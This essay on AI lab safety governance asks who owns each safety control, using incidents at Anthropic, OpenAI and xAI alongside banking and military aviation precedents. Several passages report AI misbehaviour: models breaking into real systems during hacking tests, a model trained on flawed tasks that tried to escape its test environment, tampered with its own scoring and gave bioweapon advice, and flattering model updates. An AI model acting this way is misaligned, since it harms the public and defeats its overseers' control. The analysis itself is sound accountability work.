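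To prevent a repeat, Anthropic said it would add an unusual string of characters to transcripts it published, so that filters could find them and keep them out of future training data. The problem seems to have continued, since thezvi's list of incidents from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes repeated training on such transcripts. The marker works only if someone makes sure the filters look for it, including in copies published before the marker existed.

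### A setting that turned off the filter and its logs

The same risk report describes the longest failure of a safety control in these incidents. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with making biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

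A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the system kept no record of suspicious messages and sent none to reviewers. The daily harmful-message test suggested earlier would have revealed the fault within a day if someone had run it on these platforms.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, or roughly one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

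The check on red-teamers was the weakest part of this review. The risk report says that, before April 2026, someone who wanted to misuse the model could probably have got a job with one of Anthropic's contractors, for example as a red-teamer. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming conversations had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. The review therefore suggests that widespread misuse is unlikely, but it could have missed a few cases.

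The classifiers may have had a diligent owner who was responsible only for Anthropic's public products. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off. An owner's responsibility therefore has to cover every place where the model runs, and one person has to be responsible for checking that the list of those places is complete.

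Anthropic corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said other gaps of this kind were now more likely. It also had one of its models review a draft of the new report. The review included the criticism that the company had redacted an entire incident that would have been among the most informative about its models' behaviour. The Next Web credits Anthropic with disclosing more about faults in its safeguards than any rival, but even Anthropic's record is incomplete.

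### Open test environments and faulty training tasks

Companies also have to maintain the places where they test models. To measure how well a model can hack, testers remove its usual safeguards and let it attack imitation computer systems, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three such tests. An outside organisation's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had none.

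The models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, according to thezvi. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar says Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

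Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. An outside organisation controlled that layer, while Anthropic supplied the model, and neither may have had anyone whose job was to check the two together. Anthropic now asks testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to use a monitor that stops a run and alerts a person if the model goes outside its limits.

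Anthropic blames the models' behavior as well as the test configuration. The models were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real. Someone responsible for the test environment could have kept the models off the internet but could not have changed this behavior.

The same post is unusual because it mentions owners. In one kind of training, models practise on thousands of tasks that software scores. Flaws in these tasks can teach a model to cheat, for example by fooling the scorer without doing the work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and asked the "environment owners" to test and repair the tasks they had built. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and allowed them back only after somebody had fixed them.

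Anthropic also tested what happens when such flaws remain by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same hacking simulations.

Having owners helped Anthropic repair the flaws, because it knew whom to ask, but did not prevent them from accumulating. The owners also needed time for the repairs, which they got when the company stopped other changes. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitor's warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in training. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and wants reviewers to work more closely with the owners.

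### When users noticed first

Anthropic has explained in detail why it missed two incidents that affected the quality of Claude's answers, but not its safety. In August and early September 2025, users complained of worse responses. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three separate faults: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters in some answers, and chose poorer responses too often. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reports that one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4.

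Similar complaints began in March 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long the model thought before answering, to prevent long delays. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning if the user had left a session idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
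- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of responses. It removed the line on April 20, after tests found a 3% drop in performance.

The forgetting bug got past several human and automated code reviews, tests, and employees' own use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it from staff. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change along with related code, the model found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Naming another reviewer might have helped little unless that person also saw how the parts of the code fitted together.

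Anthropic had tested the length limit for weeks and found nothing wrong, because its usual tests were too narrow. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and measures the effect of each line. It also wants more employees to use exactly the same version as the public.

Anthropic thanked users for making it possible to find the faults, but some users were angry at how long this had taken. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt that the company had dismissed their complaints. Programmers have good reason to complain when a tool gets worse at programming, but users would be much less likely to report weaker refusals.

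### Which incidents could an owner have prevented?

The table brings the answers together. "Unknown" means that the company's statements and the press reports discussed above do not settle the question.

| Incident | What failed | Owner, information and authority | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: flattering update | No release test for sycophancy | Owner unknown; testers had doubts but could not block release | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | 4 to 5 days | Restored old version; promised tests and stricter launch rules |
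| xAI, February 2025: line about Musk and Trump | Approval of prompt changes | Owner unknown; one employee could act alone | Users | Unknown | Removed the line |
| xAI, May 2025: "white genocide" replies | Approval of prompt changes | Review process existed, but someone bypassed it | Users | Unknown | Promised stricter review, public prompts and monitoring |
| xAI, July 2025: antisemitic replies | Old instructions left in the code, according to xAI | Unknown | xAI, by its own account | 16 hours | Removed old code; published new prompt |
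| xAI, from late 2025: sexualised images | Image guardrails | Safety leads existed; staff at X had information but little authority | Staff at X, months earlier | About 3 weeks from the surge to the main restrictions | Restricted editing of real people's images |
| Anthropic, before May 2025: missing dataset | Safety training data | Unknown | An employee, after tests revealed the symptom | Fixed before release | Changed training in several ways |
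| Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026: classifiers off | Bioweapon filter and its logs | Owner unknown; risk assessment left out the platforms | Unknown | 11 months | Reviewed old conversations; corrected its risk rating |
| Anthropic, August to September 2025: poorer answers | Server software | Unknown | Users | Up to a month | Fixed the faults |
| Anthropic, March to April 2026: Claude Code | Settings, code and system prompt | Reviewers existed but missed the faults | Users | 4 to 34 days for each change | Broader tests and slower releases |
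| Anthropic, spring 2026: faulty training tasks | Design and checking of tasks | Owners existed; checks could not keep up | Anthropic's monitoring and reviews | Unknown | Month-long freeze and new checks |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026: hacking tests | Isolation from the internet | Owner unknown; two organisations shared the work | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months | Checks before each test and live monitoring |

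Of these incidents, a named owner could most plausibly have prevented the missing dataset, the disabled classifiers and the open test environments. In each case, a simple check would have revealed the fault, and there is no sign that managers wanted it. The same is true of the old instructions in Grok's code, if xAI's explanation is right. A scheduled automatic check might have worked just as well, if someone had set it up and been required to respond to the result.

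If the former employees' accounts are accurate, leadership made the decisive choice in the case of Grok's images. People warned of the danger, but the company wanted fewer restrictions. OpenAI also made a choice when it released the flattering model, but a less informed one, because its leaders had good figures and only vague doubts from testers. An owner with a sycophancy test might have changed that decision by giving them a bad figure.

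Access controls would probably have done more than listing an owner in a register to prevent the unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025. The Claude Code faults and the flawed training tasks got through even though people were responsible for reviewing them. The reviewers needed broader tests, a better view of the surrounding code and enough time.

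## Who is named as responsible at AI labs today?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each created a senior post for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's officer shares the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, while OpenAI's head of preparedness runs the work that others use to decide. Google DeepMind has relied on committees. In their public documents, the three companies seldom say who looks after a particular filter, test suite or language.

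### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying it out. The RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The RSO also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

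The policy describes the post but does not name who holds it. AI Productivity reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Both men therefore held it alongside another senior job.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards. It goes through four steps:

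1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report and decide whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors.

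Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk its rivals already create. The board can replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop a release.

Naming who decides is useful when colleagues disagree. The Next Web reported that senior staff argued in August 2026 over whether to raise the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models. The policy made clear who had to settle the argument.

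Naming the people who decide is less useful when they have incomplete information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new system. It rated the risk of models helping to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", but did not account for the contractor platforms where the weapons filters were off. If Anthropic followed the same four steps then, two identifiable people approved that rating, but their approval could not make up for the missing information.

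The RSO also receives reports that the company has broken the policy, so they could end up judging their own work. Staff can therefore report instead to an executive who does not work under the RSO, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the RSO. The board gets an update on all these reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures but does not assess the results, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without noticing that a filter was off.

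At least 200 employees can read each Risk Report in full, while the public gets a version with some passages removed. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the removed passages would stop outsiders from judging the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not requested one.

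### The breaches Anthropic has published

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced its tests of how well models work on their own without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several answers.
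- The tests in one field were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It extended the deadline to six months, clarified the wording about changing tests and began tracking the missing methods. It also acknowledged in the new policy that it could not yet measure the safety margin with confidence.

Three of the four remedies therefore involved changing the policy. Some of this was sensible, since a careful test that is three days late is better than a rushed one. But the RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, so the person responsible for compliance also has a say in how hard it is to comply. The board must approve the changes, which provides some protection.

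The list also shows that a count of breaches is a poor measure of whether controls work, because a company can follow its procedures and still have a broken control. All four lapses concerned testing before release. The eleven months without weapons filters on contractor platforms were potentially much more serious, but The Next Web's account does not describe them as a breach of the policy.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to appointing an RSO, and to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, kept the post but turned many of the company's firm commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. This leaves the RSO with less to enforce, since an RSO can enforce only what the company has promised. Anthropic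 argued that if careful developers paused by themselves, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. For each model covered, the group reads one report on dangerous capabilities and another on safeguards, then advises on whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch. The company publishes its findings with each major release.

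The head of preparedness leads the technical work behind this process, according to the job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). That person can be responsible for the quality of the evidence without having the final say on a release.

Several people have been OpenAI's head of preparedness. The company announced its preparedness team in 2023 and less than a year later moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head, gave up the post by April 2025 and became an intern in one of the company's healthcare teams. OpenAI said that he had helped prepare the new framework and that it had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

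In December 2025, OpenAI advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it would be "a stressful job" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI gave the post to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). If nobody filled the post after Candela left, it was empty for about ten months. The Safety Advisory Group could continue its reviews during that time, which is an advantage of giving duties to a committee. But a committee that reviews finished reports may not notice if the work behind them is getting worse.

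OpenAI reorganised again that summer. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. Such an executive can move researchers onto a safety problem without asking another department, but also has to deliver new models and may be tempted to accept weak evidence that a model is safe.

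In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported move as part of a restructuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, because a company can keep a team's name after moving most of its people, or drop the name while the same people continue the work.

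OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite began after OpenAI's Astra model came close to the framework's critical level for hacking ability. New monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. Whoever is responsible for that monitoring needs enough authority to defend a large, permanent expense.

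In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

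For OpenAI, much of that evidence comes from its safety reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of them, resigned soon afterwards and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, October 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*). One resignation is limited evidence about a whole company, even from someone so well placed. The detail and candour of OpenAI's next few safety reports will be a better guide than either statement.

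### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave the job of approving plans for handling dangerous capabilities to corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would periodically review how well the company was carrying out the framework. The framework named no individual and did not specify which council would decide in a particular case.

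Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, reviewers assessed a model and a leadership team then decided whether to approve it, ask for more tests or require further protections. Meta did not say who was on the team.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, came closest to assigning individual risks. In a draft framework published that same month, it said it intended to appoint "risk owners", with a separate one for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control as examples. Sexualised images of real people, the cause of its worst scandal a year later, fell outside all three. The draft also described what xAI intended to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of who held each job.

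### One post, hundreds of controls

An RSO would not be responsible for most of an AI company's safety system. Anthropic's scaling policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Its separate usage policy covers many other harms, including incitement to violence. Suppose biological weapons are the only one of the ten harms in the earlier example that counts as catastrophic. With 20 languages, that harm accounts for 40 of the 400 slices (20 classifiers and 20 eval suites). Somebody else has to be responsible for the other 360, including the Swahili self-harm classifier.

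That person may exist. Anthropic and OpenAI could have internal registers as detailed as Facebook's, and they have good reasons to keep employees' names private. For example, someone trying to disable a weapons filter could use the names to choose whom to bribe or impersonate. A company could still publish how many of its controls have an owner and a deputy, and when somebody last tested each control, without identifying anyone.

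There are a few public exceptions. The clearest are the "environment owners" whom Anthropic asked to repair the particular training tasks each was responsible for. Anthropic also said in its 2024 security plans that its security team would have to review every change to its computing infrastructure, which assigns a specific check to a team, though not to a person.

Outsiders have to ask who does a job when nobody has published it. After Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Representative Greg Casar asked the company whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. The letter from his office says that Anthropic's first reply did not address whether anyone had noticed. It also says that a team at OpenAI had seen its own models communicating without permission as early as late May, but that the company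 did not escalate the matter.

Reporting channels can help when an employee doesn't know who owns the faulty part. Anthropic has one for emergencies involving harmful use, another for general safety concerns and an anonymous one for suspected breaches of its scaling policy. Someone still has to receive each report and find a colleague who can fix the problem.

### Do the rules ask for a person, a team or a process?

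The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duty to allocate responsibility, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that signed this chapter must assign four jobs to suitable people and bodies: overseeing the management of serious risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. One way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee and make executives such as the head of research responsible for the risks their departments create. Those executives then pass narrower duties to the managers of particular products or research areas.

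Under that arrangement, a different executive who does not run research or product development must monitor the work. This matters at OpenAI, where the new safety chief reportedly also runs research, and it could matter at Anthropic if the RSO's other job includes running research. Either person could manage the risks, but someone else would have to do the monitoring. The code is evidently meant to give a company both a manager who can change the work and a colleague with no stake in the launch date.

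Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, but the law does not require a named officer. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic responds to safety incidents. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy as a separate, voluntary document, so the post of Responsible Scaling Officer exists because the company chose to create it. OpenAI (2026)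 published a similar framework in May that addresses both the California law and the EU code.

New York's legislature came closer to requiring developers to name who is responsible. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The state then agreed to amendments that made the act more like California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

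| Rule | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | Executives, a board committee or similar body, and managers below them |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A published process |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Senior staff responsible for compliance, in the version passed in June 2025 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal safety team and an outside auditor |

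None of these rules requires an owner for every classifier or language, though the EU code could lead to that if managers kept dividing their duties.

American courts might expect more than the statutes do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even when most of an industry does less. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper also argues that voluntary AI standards can already influence what courts consider reasonable. A lawyer could apply the tugboat reasoning to a weapons filter that nobody had the job of testing, since a daily test costs little, but no AI case has yet established this.

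The White House accord that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has the nearest deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. They could begin by asking each company who is responsible for each of twenty randomly chosen filters and when that person last tested it.

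## When does naming a responsible person fail?

A named owner cannot keep a control working without the power, time and knowledge to do the job. Naming owners can also do harm if they protect themselves instead of users. British banking and military aviation have required named responsible individuals for about a decade or more, so they offer some evidence of what goes wrong.

### Senior managers in British banks

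After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The government and regulators responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

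A bank must have an approved person in each of its most senior posts, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee. Approval comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, or from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. It must also assign certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing, to someone on the senior team. Senior managers may delegate work but must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for.

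Some staff below the senior managers do work that could seriously harm the bank or its customers. The bank itself certifies each year that these people are fit for their jobs. The owner of a single safety classifier would be closer to these staff than to a senior manager.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94% of the senior managers who responded to its survey thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of firms. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. When supervisors find a risk, they increasingly ask the bank which senior manager will deal with it.

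As the PRA acknowledged, firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator favourable answers. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms under the regime. The small sample matters less than the fact that the regulator was asking the questions, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500. An independent survey found a more modest change, with the share of bank employees who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rising from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, though the survey's membership changed in that time.

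Regulators have punished very few people. The FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime in nearly five years and completed one successful action, according to Sheen in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. The PRA had investigated 26 people since January 2016, but the cases it had finished mostly concerned breaches of older rules. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts, which is roughly one report a year for every 2,200 posts.

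The small number of cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that firms and regulators rarely act on it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events for which they had cut a responsible person's bonus, so they were finding many failures. Not every such event involves a breach of the rules, and some happened before the regime began, but the PRA also thought the number of conduct reports looked modest.

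The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to end the legal requirement for annual certification and to give regulators the power to let firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. Large firms had complained about thousands of assessments a year, and some said the certificate had become a formality. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) introduced a first set of simpler rules, most of which took effect on April 24. Larger cuts need new legislation, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

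Those plans keep individual accountability for senior managers and loosen it for the staff below them. This is a warning for any AI company considering certifying the owner of every filter, because the paperwork grows with the number of owners and can become their main output. Some firms and other groups that HM Treasury consulted also warned that cutting too many senior posts could leave risks without an owner or overload the remaining managers.

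### The Nimrod and its duty holders

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

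The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. He found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that design changes made between 1969 and 1989 had created the danger, and that a competent safety case would have revealed it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It resembles the reports that AI companies write before releasing a model.

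Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each of them failed:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, and hid the extent of this from its customer.
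- The Ministry of Defence's project team put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the reports.

Nearly everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The work had people with relevant titles, including a safety manager, a chief airworthiness engineer and a technical assurance manager. But each of the three organisations involved could take comfort from the involvement of the other two. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called this "dilution". The ministry had so many committees and rules that it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

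The ministry created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and a system of "duty holders", who are personally and legally accountable for risks to life from flying. The head of each armed service is automatically a duty holder. Under the regulator's *RA 1020*, each head appoints others by name at two lower levels, and the regulator must endorse each choice. Appointees must have suitable experience, attend a course, and formally accept the job.

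The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reports that in 2012 the duty holders were in place and seemed to understand their role. But the new regulations had brought them a "bow wave" of work, and their responsibilities still needed to be separated more clearly from those of the organisations that supported them.

There is less evidence that duty holders have made flying safer. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* calls the existing arrangements "effective" and records three safety-related deaths that year, down from nine the year before. Those figures cover all of defence, not just flying, and are small enough that the fall could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, 12 deaths over two years would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

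The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) gives Air Command a better safety rating than the Navy, the Army or the cyber and special operations command. This fits the idea that duty holders help, but the ratings cover far more than flying, and the Navy and the Army have aviation duty holders too. The Department of National Defence's *Evaluation of the DND/CAF Airworthiness Programme* judged Canada's military airworthiness system effective and credited formal delegations and clear authority, but also audits, annual reviews of each fleet and thorough documentation, so the contribution of named people cannot be separated out.

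### Responsibility without power

Naming a responsible person fails when that person lacks the authority to fix what they are responsible for. The junior person who managed the Nimrod's safety case probably could not have made BAE finish its analysis, and certainly could not have reversed the ministry's drive to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years, which Haddon-Cave thought had distracted the whole organisation from safety. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it made an engineer responsible for a self-harm classifier but gave control of the budget and release date to people who never spoke to that engineer.

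Duty holders have a lot of power on paper. They must stop routine flying if they find a risk to life that is not both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The Military Aviation Authority says that those in charge of a fleet should have "all the levers necessary" to manage the risk, and forbids the ordinary chain of command from trying to influence their safety decisions. If planners overrule a duty holder's objection to a budget decision, a named senior officer or official must take responsibility for doing so. Even then, nobody can force the duty holder to accept the risk.

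These powers have limits. A commander with an urgent military need can order flights outside the duty holder's limits, but must then justify the decision and take over the risk. The rules set 72 hours as the longest reasonable period for this, except in the most exceptional circumstances. Duty holders can ask for more money each year but aren't guaranteed to get it.

An AI company could copy the rule about overruling. The owner of a filter could suspend the feature that the filter protects, and an executive who wanted to restore the feature before the filter was repaired would have to sign for that decision. A determined chief executive could still overrule the owner, but at xAI, where former staff say that managers ignored their warnings about Grok, the rule would at least have left a record of who made the decision.

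### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

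*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d’Avila Garcez, 2026) gives the example of a therapist who supervises several chatbots. The software alerts the therapist when a chatbot produces something on a list of warning signs. If the list is incomplete, the therapist never sees the dangerous conversation but may still be held responsible for it. Percy and d’Avila Garcez argue that human supervision works only if the person can intervene meaningfully. They compare the therapist to the driver of a partly automated car, whose attention drifts as the car proves reliable.

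The reviewers described earlier who were sent posts in a language they could not read were in a similar position. Making one of them responsible for reviewing Burmese posts would have given Facebook someone to blame, but it would not have protected anyone in Myanmar.

Haddon-Cave thought it was easy to blame "the guy with the screwdriver" and much more useful to examine the organisation behind the accident. But his review also criticised ten people by their posts: three at BAE, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and the two successive heads of defence logistics who had presided over the cuts. An investigation can therefore hold managers responsible for the conditions they created and still criticise the staff who approved reports they had not read.

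British banking regulators deal with unfair blame by judging senior managers on whether they took reasonable steps, not on whether something went wrong. For the owner of a classifier, reasonable steps might include running the agreed tests, reporting failures promptly and making written requests for help. An owner who did this would have a good defence if the company had refused funding. However, the standard rewards people for keeping evidence of their diligence, which takes time away from the work.

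### Does accountability make people careful or defensive?

Having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully only under some conditions, according to *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. People tend to think more carefully, and to question their own reasoning, if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and has a legitimate reason to ask. But people who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

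Much of that research used short laboratory tasks, often with students, so it may not predict how well an engineer will maintain a filter over three years. The evidence from banking is weaker but more realistic. Some people told the PRA that firms might choose "safe" candidates who resembled the previous manager. Firms were also nervous about hiring anyone with a critical comment in a reference. The PRA had no figures that could confirm or rule out an effect on recruitment.

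A safety owner who answers only for missed harmful messages has a reason to block too much. Suppose a classifier screens a million messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one threshold it misses 100 of them and blocks 10,000 harmless messages. At a stricter threshold it misses 50 but blocks 40,000 harmless ones. This owner will choose the stricter threshold. That may be right for biological weapons, but for self-harm it could mean refusing another 30,000 harmless messages, some of them from people looking for help.

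Owners can also protect themselves with paperwork. The Defence Safety Authority reports that people across British defence tend to treat meetings, internal assurance documents and expressions of confidence as proof that risks are under control. Its inspectors found that these did not reliably predict safe outcomes. An AI company with 400 owners could easily receive a reassuring report from each of them every month and still not know whether its risks were under control.

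Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest some ways to reduce this. A company could tell owners at the start that a colleague from another team will examine how they test their filters, without saying which results would please management. It could judge owners on the harmless messages their filters block as well as the harmful ones they miss. It could also credit owners for finding and reporting faults, since punishing them would teach everyone else to stop looking.

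### When everything waits for one person

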